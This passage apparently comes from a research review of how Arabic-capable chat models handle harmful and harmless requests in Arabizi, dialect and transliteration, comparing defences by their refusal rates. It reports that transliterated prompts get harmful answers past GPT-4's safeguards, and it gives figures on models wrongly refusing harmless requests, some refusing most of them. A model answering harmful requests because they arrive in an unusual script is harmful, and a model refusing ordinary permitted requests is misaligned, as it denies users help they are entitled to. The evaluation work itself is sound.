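The strongest reply to the developers would be a count of the people affected, but there appears to be no published figure for how many people write to chat models in Arabizi, dialect or mixed text. The Jais developers put the number of native speakers of Egyptian Arabic at over 100 million, and they argue that people naturally prefer their own dialect even though most understand MSA. But many of those speakers may type to a chat model in MSA or English. The mostly MSA prompts in AraSafe are also weak evidence of how people write to chat models, because people were paid to write them for a study.

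The missing figure for how many people write in Arabizi matters for estimating how many are wrongly refused, and how many ask for something harmful in Arabizi simply because that is how they type. It matters much less for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a harmful answer can choose whichever form works, however rare it is. Companies that run chat services could count the forms in their own logs, and even a rough percentage would help them decide how many harmless Arabizi and dialect examples to add to their training data.

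## Defences and what they cost on harmless requests

Researchers have tried to protect Arabic-capable models by telling them to convert unusual text before answering, by retraining them, and by adding filters. Converting the text cut GPT-4's rate of harmful answers to transliterated prompts from 12% to under 1%, but the published results cover only harmful prompts. Retraining on Modern Standard Arabic examples made five open models refuse slightly more harmful Arabizi prompts, and three of them also refused more harmless ones. Classifiers trained on dialect prompts score well on tests that resemble their training data but can do badly on everyday questions.

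### Converting the text before answering

Al Ghanim and colleagues tested a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer attaches to every conversation. It instructed GPT-4 to identify the language or written form of each message, restore the message to its original form, translate it into English, and answer in the original language. It also instructed GPT-4 to use its knowledge of sounds and of which words usually occur together, because the model had sometimes converted text letter by letter and produced wrong words. A shorter version left out this advice.

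The table shows the results for the 520 harmful prompts in transliteration, as percentages, with the number of harmful answers in brackets.

| Outcome | No added instructions | Full instructions | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 13.27 | 49.80 | 54.00 |
| Advice refusal | 22.50 | 33.46 | 26.15 |
| Translation | 23.46 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Misunderstanding | 28.65 | 15.58 | 18.27 |
| Unsafe | 12.12 (63) | 0.77 (4) | 1.15 (6) |

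With the full instructions, GPT-4 refused 433 prompts instead of 186. It gave 59 fewer harmful answers, misunderstood 68 fewer prompts and translated 120 fewer without answering them. It gave harmful answers to about 1% of the prompts it understood, compared with 17% to 25% before. The results for the full and shorter instructions differ by only two harmful answers, and the column for the shorter version adds up to 518 responses instead of 520, so the advice about sounds may not have mattered.

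Al Ghanim and colleagues expect training GPT-4 on adversarial prompts in MSA to be the most effective defence, and they present the instructions as a stand-in for that training. The result is weak evidence for their view, because the instructions also sent every request through English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 2 of the 520 prompts in plain English and 13 in MSA, so its English safety training may explain most of the result.

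The published table has no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 refuses them. Better comprehension might make GPT-4 refuse fewer harmless requests, but an instruction to inspect unusual text might make it refuse more. GPT-4 still misunderstood 81 of the 520 prompts, and if it misread harmless messages as often, about one in six would get a confused or irrelevant answer. The translation step would also make replies slower and more expensive.

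Arabizi would probably be harder to restore to Arabic script than transliteration, because its spelling varies and leaves out more information. A separate conversion model might help. In *Nile-Chat* (Shang, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin scripts scored 81 out of 100 on converting text between them, while Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model it was built from, scored 26. The measure, chrF, counts the character sequences that the output shares with a reference. But Claude had produced the Latin-script side of both the training and test passages, so the score may be lower on spelling that people actually use.

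Developers are also starting to train general models to convert between Arabic script and Arabizi. *Jais 3* describes 206,249 training examples in seven dialects, of which 170,111 remained after filtering. A model trained on them should restore Arabizi to Arabic script more accurately, but the examples don't teach it to refuse harmful requests.

### Retraining with refusals and helpful answers

Zbib and colleagues retrained their five open models on different mixtures of harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They measured B and H on AraSafe for each version, discarded those that refused fewer than 90% of harmful prompts, and kept the one with the lowest B. The 90% target is only an illustration, and a service for medical questions might accept a lower H to avoid refusing patients' harmless questions.

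Training only on refusals eventually made the models refuse almost everything, but the two Qwen models were usable partway through training. After ten steps, the 7-billion-parameter version had a B of 18.4% and an H of 92.0%, almost identical to the best result from mixed training. Five steps later, its B was 38.6%. For ALLaM and Llama, B rose from 30% or less at step five to about 100% at step ten. Adding harmless examples therefore mainly made it less important to stop training at exactly the right step.

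The table shows the selected versions. The last two columns give the changes as approximate numbers of prompts, out of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful ones.

| Model | B / H before | B / H after | Change in harmless prompts refused | Change in harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | −310 | +76 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | −1,600 | +192 |
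| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | +1,240 | +166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | +1,420 | +272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | +1,120 | +283 |

ALLaM and Fanar improved on both measures. Llama wrongly refused about seven more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one it refused, and the Qwen models wrongly refused four or five more. A 95% target would have led to many more wrong refusals. Among ALLaM's mixed-training versions that met the target, the lowest B was 39.9%. Llama and the Qwen models would have needed a B of 27% to 31%.

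The results are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best versions using the same AraSafe prompts they used to report the results. They repeated the selected training runs with two other random seeds, and four models stayed above 90% each time. Fanar did so in two of three runs, averaging 89.95%.

No single training mixture worked for every model. Fanar needed refusals in 20% of its training examples to reach the target, while the other four needed only 5%. With 20% refusals, ALLaM's H ranged from 83.9% to 94.7% over five runs whose only reported difference was the order of examples in the file. The cause is unclear because the training software reshuffled the examples anyway, and the exact number used in each run is missing from the records.

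#### Arabizi after retraining

Zbib and colleagues retested the selected versions on the 210 harmful and 520 harmless Arabizi prompts. The harmful training examples were all in MSA, so any improvement on Arabizi had to carry over from MSA. The last two columns give H minus B, the rough measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests.

| Model | B / H before | B / H after | H − B before | H − B after |
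|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 | 25.0 | 31.5 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 | 34.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 | 21.7 | 32.1 |

H rose in all five models, but none reached 90%. Fanar improved most clearly, refusing 20 more harmful prompts and slightly fewer harmless ones. Llama refused only 10 more harmful prompts but 39 more harmless ones, so it became more cautious in general and no better at recognising harm. By the end, it refused more than half of harmless Arabizi requests.

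The increases for ALLaM and Llama are only 10 prompts out of 210 each, so they could be partly chance, and the judge was wrong on about a quarter of the Arabizi responses in the human audit. Using the same prompts and judge both times should cancel some of this error. The paper doesn't report how many individual prompts changed from answered to refused and how many changed the other way, which would give a better test.

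The gains in Arabizi were also smaller than in MSA. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 13.3 points of H in Arabizi and 22.5 on AraSafe, while Llama gained 4.8 in Arabizi and 13.2 on AraSafe. The two sets contain different prompts, so the comparison is rough. There are no published results for the retrained models in Egyptian or Levantine.

### Preference training and guards

After mixed training, Zbib and colleagues tried adding preference training on pairs of answers, and also Llama Guard 3, a safeguard model from Meta that runs alongside the chat model. The table shows B / H on AraSafe.

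| Model | Mixed training | Mixed training and preference training | Mixed training and guard | Guard without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 16.9 / 89.2 | 19.4 / 86.7 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | 22.0 / 93.7 | 5.4 / 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 18.5 / 89.9 | 14.0 / 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 14.8 / 82.4 | 10.1 / 72.8 |
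| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 11.6 / 86.9 | 8.8 / 71.5 |

For harmless prompts, one version of the preference training favoured a helpful answer over a refusal, and the other compared two helpful answers. The table uses the first version for every model except Fanar, for which the researchers measured only the second. They estimated Fanar's missing result from the other models, but that estimate is not evidence about Fanar.

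Preference training made Llama and Fanar refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made the Qwen models refuse fewer of both. ALLaM's H fell by four points, with almost no change in B. Marking refusals of harmless prompts as mistakes usually made little difference. Four models have results both with and without this marking, for three orderings of the examples, and B differed by about three points or less in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception involved a Llama run that refused most harmless prompts. In Llama's other two comparisons, the version with the marking refused slightly more harmless prompts, although the marking was meant to discourage this.

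The 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave the best result, with the version that compared two helpful answers. In one run its B was 14.8% and its H was 90.5%, so it met the target while refusing fewer harmless prompts than after mixed training. But preference training could also fail badly. Two Llama runs with the same version nominally differed only in the order of the examples, yet one refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. The researchers ran each only once, so a developer would need to measure B for every trained copy before release.

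The guard results are harder to interpret. A filter that only blocks messages can't remove refusals, so it should not lower B or H. But Fanar's B fell from 28.8% to 5.4% when the researchers added the guard to the original model, and H fell in four of the five models when they added it after mixed training. The guard must have done something other than block, such as replacing the model's own decision, but the paper doesn't explain how the guard and the model worked together. Llama Guard 3 also doesn't officially support Arabic, so these results are weak evidence about guards built for it.

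Zbib and colleagues also scored prompts using the models' internal activity, which tends to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The model should refuse when the score exceeds a threshold. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a threshold gave a B of 6.4% and an H of 83.3%, both better than the original model's. For Llama, it gave a B of 19.5% and an H of 93.5%, slightly better than mixed training. ALLaM reached an H of 95.0%, but its B rose to 27.5%. This approach needs no retraining, but each model needs its own threshold.

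The paper has Arabizi results only for mixed training. A model's internal activity may differ when it reads Arabic in Latin letters, so a threshold set on MSA prompts would need retesting on Arabizi prompts.

### Classifiers trained on dialect prompts

A developer can also block harmful requests before they reach the chat model. Zaghouani and colleagues trained MARBERTv2, the language model built on Arabic tweets, to classify the prompts in ArabicDialectSafety as safe or unsafe. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.95.

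About 80% of the prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would be 80% accurate. Macro-F1 avoids this problem because it treats the two classes as equally important. For each class, precision is the share of the prompts the classifier puts there that belong there, and recall is the share of the prompts belonging there that it finds. Then:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
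- Macro-F1 = (F1 for harmful prompts + F1 for harmless prompts) ÷ 2

MARBERTv2 missed 79 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 64 harmless ones out of 4,810. The published totals imply that about 3,850 of the prompts were harmful and 960 harmless, which gives:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Harmless | 91.9% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| **Macro-F1** | | | **95.4%** |

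A classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 89% for harmful prompts and zero for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 would be 44%.

MARBERTv2 scored between 0.95 and 0.97 in every variety except Moroccan, where it scored 0.85. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that it scored lower in Moroccan because Moroccan vocabulary is further from the other varieties and rarer in the text that Arabic models learn from. The test was also easier in Palestinian and Algerian, where the harmless prompts are all on a subject that has no harmful ones. That difference can't fully explain the lower Moroccan score, because harmless and harmful prompts also share subjects in Syrian and Egyptian, where MARBERTv2 scored 0.96.

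A much simpler classifier that only weighs words and short letter sequences scored 0.93 overall. Vocabulary is therefore enough to classify most of these prompts, and real messages may be harder to sort. Four chat models given 14 worked examples instead of training scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

#### Everyday questions

MARBERTv2 wrongly flags about 6.7% of harmless prompts. If a service received 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, then at these rates the classifier would catch 98 of the harmful messages and block about 660 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked messages would be harmless.

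Classifiers may do worse on everyday questions. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained classifiers on ArabicDialectSafety prompts and tested them on a mixture that included AraSafe. About 80% of the training prompts were harmful, compared with 49% of the test prompts. Of the 22 entries for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, three scored above 0.9 and about half scored below 0.72.

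Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, retrained an older Jais model as a classifier and added 7,607 harmless AraSafe prompts in MSA to its training data. Their entry tied for first place with a score of 0.984. Without the added prompts, the same classifier scored 0.624. It flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, although only 3,851 were harmful, so it wrongly flagged at least 65% of the harmless ones. Training the classifier to treat MSA and dialect as separate classes added only 0.001 to the score.

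The large gain from AraSafe may come partly from how the organisers built the test. Judging by the published counts, the roughly 3,000 AraSafe prompts in the test were all or nearly all harmless, while the harmful prompts came from ArabicDialectSafety. A classifier could therefore score well in MSA by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The score of 0.984 would be more convincing if the classifier had achieved it on harmless questions from a third source.

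The dialect results don't depend on AraSafe in the same way. Khairallah and Zubiaga's classifier was right on 93.6% of the Moroccan prompts, compared with 87% for MARBERTv2, which is about 30 errors instead of 61, apparently on the same 469 prompts. It was still less accurate on Moroccan than on any other variety. Neither study reports results on Arabizi, and Alam and colleagues leave code-switched text for future work.

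### Training on native Arabizi and dialect

The classifiers learned from native speakers' dialect prompts, but classifiers only label requests. Zbib and colleagues call for training chat models on native dialect and Arabizi examples too. A search for 2026 studies found none that trained a chat model on such examples and then measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, though it could have missed some, especially unpublished company work.

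The closest case found is Nile-Chat. Shang and colleagues used Egyptian Arabic in Latin script for about a quarter of the data in every stage of its training, including preference training. They produced much of this text by using Claude to translate English instructions into Egyptian Arabic and to convert Arabic script into Latin letters.

After the researchers' first round of training on example answers, human testers found that the model often refused legitimate questions. The researchers then used half of the safety-related examples to train the model to prefer the original answers over its own. They don't report refusal rates before and after this step, so it is unclear how far it solved the problem or whether it weakened refusals of harmful requests.

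The training improved how well the model reads Arabizi. On a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, the 12-billion-parameter Nile-Chat answered 53.7% of the Latin-script questions correctly, compared with 37.5% for Gemma 3 12B and 25% for random guessing. None of the paper's benchmarks measures refusals, so it is unclear whether better reading made the model safer.

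The Nile-Chat models are public, so other researchers could compare B and H in Arabizi for Nile-Chat and Gemma. But these models differ in much more than their safety examples. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same harmful and harmless requests. For one copy, all the requests would be in MSA. For the other, native speakers would rewrite some of them in Arabizi.
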